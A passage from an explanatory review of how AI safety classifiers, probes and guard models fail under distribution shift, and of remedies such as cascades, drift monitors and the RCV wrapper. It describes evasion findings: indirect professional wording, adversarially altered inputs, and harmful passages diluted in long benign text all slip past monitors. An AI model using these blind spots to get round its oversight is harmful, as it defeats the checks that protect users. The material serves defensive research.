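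A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that detects that attack will lose its weight when the dataset is missing. Six of the 14 Llama features classed as shortcuts depended on Mosscap, which supplied nearly all the examples of users trying to extract a password, so some of those six may be genuine signs of that attack.

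Removing all 14 features lowered average AUC on left-out datasets with both labels only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Other features among the more than 131,000 in the list apparently carry similar information, so a probe can use those instead.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out text from the same two datasets, but only 0% to 43% on harmful requests from two other datasets. On new harmless text, accuracy was 79% to 95%, so the probes mostly labelled unfamiliar requests safe.

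They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests to break the pattern, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of requests in the harmful datasets, much as Karne's guard learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of harm. They also reacted to particular words, flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, many of which contain violent-sounding words.

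Training on one dataset per label is close to a worst case, because any difference between the two datasets predicts the label, whether it concerns harm or punctuation. Fomin's probes were trained on 16 datasets at a time and did far better on new datasets. Wang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on familiar data. So the test on familiar data was easy, but this doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words.

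### What seven standard remedies achieved

Researchers have spent more than a decade on methods for *domain generalisation*, which means training a model on several data sources so that it does well on one it hasn't seen. Fomin tried seven of these methods, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last in the table on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | How it works | Change on left-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|---|
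| Adversarial domain training | Learns features that make it hard to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Deletes the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Inverse-frequency weighting | Gives every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Inverse-square-root weighting | Reduces the influence of large datasets less strongly | −0.5 |
| Category weighting | Gives every type of attack the same total weight | −0.8 |
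| Class balancing | Gives malicious and harmless examples equal weight within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Shortcut removal | Sets the 22 low-retention features to zero | +0.7 |

The changes appear to be in accuracy and the gaps above are in AUC, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But the Llama probe's accuracy on left-out datasets was 81.8%, so even with a gain of 0.4 points it would still get almost one verdict in five wrong.

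The three weighting methods change how much each example counts in training. Suppose one dataset has 10,000 examples and another has 400. The larger one normally has 25 times as much influence. Inverse-square-root weighting reduces this to five times, and inverse-frequency weighting makes the two equal. Neither removes the link between a dataset and its label, because a dataset containing only malicious examples still does after they are given less weight. Class balancing could help even less, because the original probe already gave the two labels equal weight overall.

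Adversarial domain training attacks the link more directly. One network turns the activations into features, a second uses them to predict harm, and a third uses them to name the dataset. Training rewards the first network when the second succeeds and when the third fails. In simplified form, the first network minimises

$$L = L_{harm} - \lambda L_{dataset}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly it tries to disguise the source. The average gain of 0.4 points concealed large swings, with a rise of 13 points on one dataset and a fall of 9 on another. Fomin found no setting that improved the average and gave stable results across random seeds, but does not rule out that one exists.

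Subspace projection is simpler. If the columns of $U$ are the 16 directions that best identify the dataset, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the method replaces an activation vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - UU^{T}h$$

and trains the probe on what remains. This made accuracy worse, and the reason probably applies to adversarial training as well. Suppose all the training emails with planted instructions come from one dataset, and one number in the activations is high for them. That number identifies the dataset, but it may also be the probe's best sign of a planted instruction. Deleting it stops the probe from recognising the source and makes it worse at finding planted instructions anywhere else.

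Several measurements support this explanation. Deleting 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss of 1.75 points came from the particular directions removed. About 9.2% of the safety probe's weight vector lay within those directions, compared with 0.4% for random ones. Accuracy also rose by 21 points on one collection of emails with planted instructions but fell by 34 on the set of planted tool outputs. The deleted signal had been causing errors on the emails, but it was necessary for classifying the tool outputs correctly.

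The overlap is partial, since more than 90% of the weight vector lies outside those directions. Fomin presents it as consistent with entangled signals, not as proof of them. A method that could separate the misleading part of a signal from the useful part might still work. Of the seven methods, only shortcut removal attempts this, and it was the only one with a consistent gain.

### Plain training is hard to beat

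Researchers in image recognition had already found the same disappointing result. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared special methods for domain generalisation with plain training, which minimises the average error over all the training data. Under the same conditions, no special method beat plain training by more than one point. An earlier version, from 2020, covered 45,900 networks trained on seven image datasets.

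Many of the earlier gains came from unequal comparisons, in which researchers used different networks or tuned their own method more carefully. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings without looking at the new domain. This also limits what a developer could gain by tuning Fomin's remedies further, because a setting that works on the left-out data is useful only if the developer could have picked it without seeing that data.

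*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) cites that study and one other as evidence that many methods designed to handle such shifts do not consistently beat plain training. It adds that combining several models often brings substantial gains.

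The closest precedent for language is *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduces BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets across five tasks. In the toxicity task, a model is trained on public comments from one platform and tested on other material, including subtly hateful tweets and machine-written statements about minority groups. Across the benchmark, five established robustness methods gave no significant improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

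BOSS also shows how much results depend on the choice of test data. One model trained on Amazon product reviews was 91% accurate on other Amazon reviews, 93% on IMDb film reviews and 47% on DynaSent, a deliberately difficult set. Testing only on IMDb would have suggested that the shift was harmless. Yuan and colleagues chose datasets that differed from the training data and caused large drops in accuracy, so the drops they report are larger than those from a typical new source.

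In most of the toxicity comparisons, models that did better on familiar data also did better on unfamiliar data, but by a smaller amount. The three Baszta models ranked in the opposite order on unfamiliar data, but their familiar scores differed much less than those in Yuan et al., which varied model size and the amount of training. A large improvement on familiar data therefore usually carries over in part to unfamiliar data.

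Later work has mostly accepted the older finding. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still starts its new comparison from it. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* warns that forcing a pretrained model to ignore differences between domains can erase useful features, which is roughly what happened in Fomin's projection experiment. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) discusses methods that also use unlabelled examples from the new domain. These could suit operators, who collect unlabelled inputs as soon as a classifier goes live.

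Broader training data may help more than a better training method. *GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company developed a small detector of malicious prompts. The first version had an F1 of only 0.46 on a dataset it had not seen. Later measures to reduce overfitting raised F1 by 0.048 with the data unchanged. Dropping several datasets for licensing reasons lowered it by about 0.16, and longer training recovered just 0.023. The exact figures mean little because the team ran these trials to guide development, using small or makeshift test sets.

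*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), a more careful follow-up to Fomin's study, found a modest gain by changing which activations the probe reads. A probe can't be given an instruction, but the LLM it monitors can, so David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message asking the LLM to classify it, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. The system does this on a temporary branch of the LLM's computation, which it then discards, so the answer to the user doesn't change.

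Leave-one-dataset-out tests covered 13 benchmarks and three LLMs. On a scale of 0 to 100, the instruction raised average AUC by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B, whose probe was already near its maximum. It helped in 22 of 27 LLM-dataset combinations, mostly where the probe had been weak. For Llama, AUC on HarmBench rose from 81 to 91.

The instruction did not have to mention harm. Asking the LLM to sort messages into "A" and "B", without explaining the letters, worked about as well for ranking as asking for "malicious" or "benign". Naming the real classes helped only at strict thresholds. The request to classify seems to make the LLM represent harmful inputs from different sources more similarly. In Gemma, using activations produced with this request raised a probe's AUC on an unseen source from 0.74 to 0.93.

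Some of the benefit comes from adding any text. In 38 of 52 comparisons, the classification instruction did better than a neutral instruction to read the message carefully, with a median gain of 1.8 points for Llama. David and Fomin do not claim to have closed the gap. They also scored every dataset's malicious inputs against one shared set of harmless ones, so their gains can't be compared directly with the earlier 8.4 points.

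### Public prompts and new ones

Nobody outside the companies that make guard models knows exactly what most of them were trained on, so researchers often cannot test them on a dataset known to have been left out of training. They can write new prompts instead. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

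These accuracy figures are hard to compare because about 500 of the public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the new ones are. A lenient guard gets most harmless prompts right, so it will score higher on the public set even if it detects harm equally well in both. The last column of the table gives approximate recall on harmful prompts alone, calculated from Young's totals by assuming that each guard labelled all ten harmless new prompts correctly. If a guard mislabelled any of them, its recall on the new prompts would be up to seven points higher.

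| Guard model | Accuracy, public → new | Recall on harmful prompts, public → new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 91% → 29% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% → 41.5% | 85% → 37% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 83% → 43% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% → 29.7% | 34% → 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 22% → 19% |

Llama Guard's accuracy drops by 26 points, but its recall barely changes because it missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets. For the three best guards, recall drops slightly more than accuracy, so they do have trouble generalising. However, the published accuracy gaps are a poor guide to which guards generalise best.

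The drop is too large to be explained by chance, since Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new prompts. But that margin covers only random variation, and the prompts are not a random sample. They reflect ideas from a single study about what would fool a guard, and 75 of the 145 use a research or business framing.

Contamination is a second possibility. If the public prompts, or close copies of them, were in a guard's training data, its score on them would partly measure memorization. Young considers this plausible but acknowledges that the results can't establish it.

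The new prompts were also harder because they put harmful aims in ordinary professional language, while prompts in public benchmarks tend to state them openly. In one example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. A real employee could send the same message, and a classifier given only that message cannot check who sent it.

Karne's experiment suggests that this difference in wording alone could produce most of the gap. Qwen3Guard's recall was 59 points lower when Karne worded the same harmful requests indirectly instead of bluntly. To isolate the effect of contamination, a researcher could write new prompts as blunt as the public ones. If guards missed many of those too, memorization would become the better explanation for the gap.

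*NodeSyn* (2026) offers a little more evidence that difficulty matters. Guard models let through a larger share of its newly generated queries than of human-written or generic synthetic queries. If the generic queries were also new to the guard models, novelty alone can't explain the difference.

An operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing on its own traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail whose developers built test sets for six new threats mainly from live inputs, excluding the examples used to train it. Such tests reflect the mix of wording the service receives, and no public guard model could have trained on them. But they cover only threats the developers have already noticed. Pham and colleagues similarly warn that good benchmark results for UniGuard do not guarantee safety in open-ended use.

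### Judging responses from a different LLM

Whenever an operator replaces an LLM, the classifier that labels its responses receives data from a new source. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, against 6,642 human labels. Accuracy was often close to chance and varied with the LLM, the category of harm and the way the request was made. Even when requests made no attempt at evasion, the HarmBench classifier correctly labeled about 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

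These figures make the judges look worse than they would in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That removed nearly all the easy cases, such as clear refusals. The low average is less informative than the variation between kinds of harm, some of which were much harder to judge than others. A new threshold would not have solved the problem, because the scores often failed to separate harmful responses from harmless ones. An operator who switches to another LLM would need to compare the judge with human labels again, using responses from the new model.

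## What can be done without changing the classifier?

Customers of a closed moderation service can't retrain its classifier, but they can decide what text it receives, which cases go to a second model, and when a person checks the results. The simplest fix for problems caused by retrieved documents is to leave them out of the classifier's input.

### Checking the query alone

A RAG application combines the documents and the query into a prompt itself, so it can send the classifier only the query instead of relying on an instruction to ignore the rest. Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises customers of its Bedrock Guardrails service that a RAG application may need to check only the user's input, without search results, system instructions or conversation history. Developers mark the part to check with tags. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* also describes checking the query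 before the search runs, so that the application doesn't retrieve documents for a query it will block.

The retrieval experiment by She and colleagues also tests this remedy, because it compared each classifier's verdicts with and without documents. Leaving the documents out would have eliminated the 7.3-point rise in missed harmful queries but brought back some false alarms on safe queries. The two gpt-oss models, which made the fewest errors on harmful queries, had the highest false positive rates on safe ones. However, the safe queries were chosen to sound dangerous, so leaving the documents out should bring back fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic.

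For responses, the classifier would receive the query and the answer without the passages. When the verdicts with and without the passages differed, the verdict without them was also right in most of the cases that She et al. checked by hand.

If the documents themselves might contain something harmful, the application has to check them separately. Each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, and its errors are independent, about 4.9% of queries with five harmless documents will have at least one flagged. The application could drop the flagged document and answer from the other four, so a false alarm would do much less harm than if the application refused the query.

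Separate checks don't work when the verdict depends on how the parts fit together, as when an answer has to be compared with a retrieved statute. Conversation history raises the same problem, since a classifier can't judge "How much of it would I need?" without the previous message. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of harmful tasks for computer-use agents, splits each task into steps that look harmless individually. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4% of the tasks when given only the first step and 27% when given all the steps together. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the figures were 0.9% and 16%. Joining the steps helped, but both models still missed most of the tasks.

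A classifier that sees only the query also has to predict how the LLM will respond. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) argues that such a classifier must reject every prompt that could lead any model to produce harm, even if the model in use would refuse it. The paper proposes checking the response at a few points while the LLM is writing it. The verdict then depends on what this particular model does, though the user may see some harmful text before the system stops.

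*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes an entry in a text-analysis competition to classify traces (records of a model's steps) as safe or unsafe. A fine-tuned classifier scored an F1 of 0.834 on familiar data but 0.448 on the shifted test set. The team then had Claude Sonnet judge whether the query was harmful and checked separately whether the trace contained a refusal. This approach scored 0.640. Splitting the question may not explain the whole gain, because the team also replaced a small classifier with a much larger general model. Combining these checks with several other LLM judgments raised the final score only to 0.66.

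### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

A cascade saves money by using the larger model only where it is likely to help. A cheap classifier scores every input, and two thresholds decide what happens next. If $p(x)$ is the probe's score and $\tau_1 < \tau_2$ are the thresholds, the verdict is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{safe} & \text{if } p(x) \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the larger model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < p(x) < \tau_2 \\ \text{unsafe} & \text{if } p(x) \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

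If the cascade defers a share $d$ of inputs to the LLM, and the inputs are of similar length, the average cost per input is $c_{probe} + d \times c_{LLM}$. The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the LLM classifiers, so almost all of their cascade's cost comes from the deferred inputs.

In tests, a cascade that deferred about 8% of cases from the rolling-window probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. A cheaper setting, which cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash, still had a lower error than Flash alone. Deferring more cases than the optimum made the results worse, because Flash isn't better than the probe at everything. For example, Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% of harmless cybersecurity questions, while the probe flagged 6.7%.

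The saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap for most settings of the cascade. Kramár and colleagues also chose the best deferral rate by comparing errors on the test data, which probably makes the cascade look slightly more accurate than it is. They consider this acceptable because they varied only one quantity.

A cascade can fail under distribution shift if the shift makes its first stage confidently wrong. For example, a probe that averages its token scores gives a long input with one harmful passage almost the same score as a harmless input, so no pair of thresholds could defer the harmful input without deferring nearly all the harmless traffic. The Gemini cascade worked on long inputs because its probe already handled them well.

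Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, address this problem by training a second probe to predict when the larger model would help. Their task was to detect high-stakes conversations, which include medical ones as well as harmful ones. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the value of deferring is

$$v(x, y) = P_{expert}(y \mid x) - P_{probe}(y \mid x)$$

This is how much more probability the larger model gives to the correct label than the first probe does. In one example, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The first probe was almost certain that the conversation was low-stakes, so a rule based on uncertainty would have kept that label. The second probe deferred the conversation to the larger model, which classified it correctly. In another example, a wrist scan report, the first probe was right and the larger model would have overruled it.

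When the system could defer up to 35% of inputs, this method raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over deferring the most uncertain cases. But some of the gain may come from training the second probe on labelled examples from the four test datasets, since the first was trained only on synthetic conversations. The method also provides a statistical guarantee on either the number of deferrals or the error rate, but only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. On a new kind of input, both probes could fail together because they use the same activations.

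Other routing methods have similar limits. *SafeRoute* (2025) trains a router to find cases that a small guard model gets wrong and a large one gets right. *D²-Monitor* (2026) works with LLMs that refine a whole text over several steps. It treats a case as doubtful when the probe's score keeps returning to the decision boundary during those steps. This signal predicts many of the probe's failures, but the paper does not solve calibration under shift, which it describes as a long-standing open problem.

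An operator could also send a small random sample of the confident verdicts to the larger model. This would correct few errors, but it would show how common confident errors are.

### Noticing that the traffic has changed

Correct labels for live traffic usually arrive late or never, so an operator may not notice that a classifier has become less accurate. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong tested a monitor that needs only the classifier's scores. It keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores and compares them with a fixed reference set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

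$$D = \max_s \left| F_{recent}(s) - F_{reference}(s) \right|$$

where $F(s)$ is the share of scores at or below $s$. If 95% of the reference scores but only 70% of the recent ones are below 0.2, then $D$ is at least 0.25. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams with no shift, recorded the highest $D$ in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted prompts. Across four classifiers and five kinds of shift, the monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs. In 86.8% of them, the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift raised no alarm. The table shows the average number of shifted inputs before the alarm for three of the five kinds of shift.

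| Classifier | Reworded prompts | Prompts in Singlish | Prompts in long harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 |

These results show that the monitor can detect a change in scores, but not that it can detect a loss of accuracy. The reference prompts were all harmless and the shifted prompts were mostly harmful, so a classifier that correctly gave the shifted prompts high scores would also have set off the alarm. In the last column, the software cut each input to 1,000 characters, which left only the harmless surrounding text in two thirds of them, so the monitor was mostly detecting an unfamiliar format.

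The monitor did worst in the most important case, when the classifier scores harmful inputs as safe. Leong collected 22 harmful inputs altered so that DeBERTa would score them as safe, and the monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed this shift in 38 of 40 runs. The monitor can't detect a shift when the scores look like those of harmless traffic. The same could happen when dilution makes a classifier confidently label long harmful inputs "safe".

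When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included creative writing, code and conversations, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. Operators should therefore set the monitor's threshold using their own traffic rather than a public dataset.

Small, persistent shifts are also hard to detect within a window of 100 scores. In a simulation, the KS monitor detected shifts reliably only once about 20% of the traffic had changed. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a shift affecting only 4% of inputs after about 930 inputs. However, its false alarm rate on mixed harmless traffic was almost 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not resolve the contradiction.

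### Adjusting decisions after an alarm

After an alarm, Leong's system uses *conformal prediction* to try to identify which verdicts are still reliable. This method gives each input a set of plausible labels. For each of a set of labelled examples, the system calculates one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. It then finds a limit that covers 90% of these values. If the limit is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. An input with probabilities of 60% and 40% would get both labels, and the system would abstain.

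This limit may be wrong for the new traffic, so the system recalculates it, giving more weight to labelled examples that resemble recent inputs. It measures resemblance by training a simple classifier to tell old inputs from new ones by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text inside the safety classifier. This failed without warning for three of the four safety classifiers. The old and new embeddings were so easy to separate that every labelled example received the same minimum weight, and the limit barely changed.

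Reducing each embedding from thousands of numbers to 32 fixed this for two of the classifiers on one kind of shift. The share of inputs whose label set contained the correct label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. These gains may be less useful than they look, because a system can raise this share by including both labels in most sets, which would send most inputs to a reviewer. Leong did not measure how often this happened. In addition, all the labelled examples were harmless and all the new inputs were harmful, so reweighting had to correct for a change in the labels as well as in the text.

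### Estimating when a verdict is wrong

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) presents RCV, a wrapper that leaves the safety classifier unchanged but reads its internal activations. One probe estimates how likely a "safe" verdict is to be wrong, and another does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. If the estimate shows that a verdict is more likely wrong than right, RCV reverses it instead of abstaining.

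The "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts need separate probes because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict is a false alarm. Separate probes outperformed a single shared probe in all 60 comparisons.

Here "correct" means in agreement with the operator's written policy, as applied by GPT-5-Nano. This is how RCV changed three classifiers on two datasets:

| Classifier and dataset | Agreement with policy | Missed unsafe items caught | False positive rate |
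|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

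Agreement rose in all six cases, but false positives also rose in three. Agreement is the better summary because the share of missed items caught doesn't count correct "unsafe" verdicts that RCV wrongly reversed. Sandoval and Topcu also scored the results against human labels, which RCV had not used, and agreement with those labels rose in four cases and fell in two. GPT-5-Nano matched the human labels only 92% to 93% of the time, and a wrapper trained on its judgments will tend towards that level.

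RCV can also help with some confident errors. A version that used only the classifier's score, not its activations, caught fewer of the missed items in every test, by 9 to 49 percentage points. The activations evidently contain signs of harm that the score doesn't reflect. But RCV needs access to those activations, so it wouldn't work with a closed moderation service.

### Repairing the wrapper as traffic changes

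RCV's error estimates also serve as a monitor, which raises an alarm when low estimates of correctness become more common than in normal traffic. Sandoval and Topcu tested this on Llama Guard 3 by introducing each of ten harm categories that the probes had not seen in training. The new category's share of traffic rose from zero to 30% over 19,000 inputs.

The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, when the new category had reached a median share of 11.5%. At that rate of increase, about 420 inputs from the new category would have passed through by then. The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 streams without a shift. A KS monitor on the classifier's scores also detected all 100 shifts. It did so slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%, but raised no false alarms. RCV's main advantage is therefore what it can do after an alarm.

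After each alarm, the operator labels 300 recent inputs and retrains the probes. The operator then uses another 300 labelled inputs to test whether recall and the false positive rate are within five percentage points of their values before the shift. If not, the operator labels another batch and retrains the probes again, fine-tuning the classifier only if four attempts fail. This procedure repaired 79 of 100 episodes, 64 on the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600 and the maximum was 1,500.

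"Repaired" means only that the updated system passed this test. In 35 of the 79 episodes, the new probes had no better recall than the old ones, and the median improvement was 1.4 points. The recall measurements had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so some systems may have needed no repair, and others may have passed by luck. When Sandoval and Topcu used all their data, up to 3,720 labels per episode, the number of repairs rose only to 87.

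In one of the failed episodes, fine-tuning with five random seeds raised Llama Guard's own recall by 6.3 points but produced too many false positives in four of the five runs. With new probes fitted to the fine-tuned model, all five runs met the standard on a larger test set.

Repeated shifts were harder to handle. Sandoval and Topcu introduced new categories one at a time in five sequences. After each successful repair, they added the category to what the monitor treated as normal traffic. The sequences had between zero and four successful repairs before they ended. Three ended with a case that needed fine-tuning, and two ended when a new category caused no alarm. Without an alarm, nobody labels anything, so the operator can't know whether the new category did any harm. All the shifts were simulated in English, single-turn data, and none involved retrieved documents.

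### When the model underneath changes

A probe depends on one version of the model whose activations it reads. Updating that model may change the activations even when the traffic stays the same. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain et al., 2026) simulated this with a simple toxicity classifier trained on a Qwen model's embeddings of public comments. The paper kept the classifier fixed and added increasing amounts of random noise to the embeddings.

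The classifier's AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Its confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of its wrong verdicts. An operator who watched only average confidence could easily have missed the failure.

Random noise can destroy the link between the classifier's score and the correct label without pulling the scores towards zero, where confidence is lowest. The classifier gives a text with embedding $z$ a raw score of $w \cdot z + b$, and noise $\varepsilon$ in the embedding adds $w \cdot \varepsilon$ to that score. If the noise moves the score from 3 to −3, the verdict reverses, but the confidence is 95% both times.

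The experiment doesn't show how often real updates cause such a collapse. Under Sahoo and colleagues' main formula, the noise that caused it turns an embedding by about 31 degrees. The formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, which gives a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself. They describe the noise as about 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of about one degree, but that is true only for one kind of drift they tested, which moves every embedding a fixed distance. A minor update might change an embedding far less than 31 degrees, while a new model could change it completely.

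A monitor that compares the embeddings directly might detect such a change. Leong tested one on shifted traffic, and it raised an alarm in all 120 streams, with false alarm rates of 0% to 10% depending on the classifier. But it can't distinguish a harmless change in the embeddings from one that ruins the classifier. An operator can check which has happened by rerunning a fixed set of labelled examples through the updated model before releasing it. Sahoo and colleagues go further and recommend retraining the classifier after every update.
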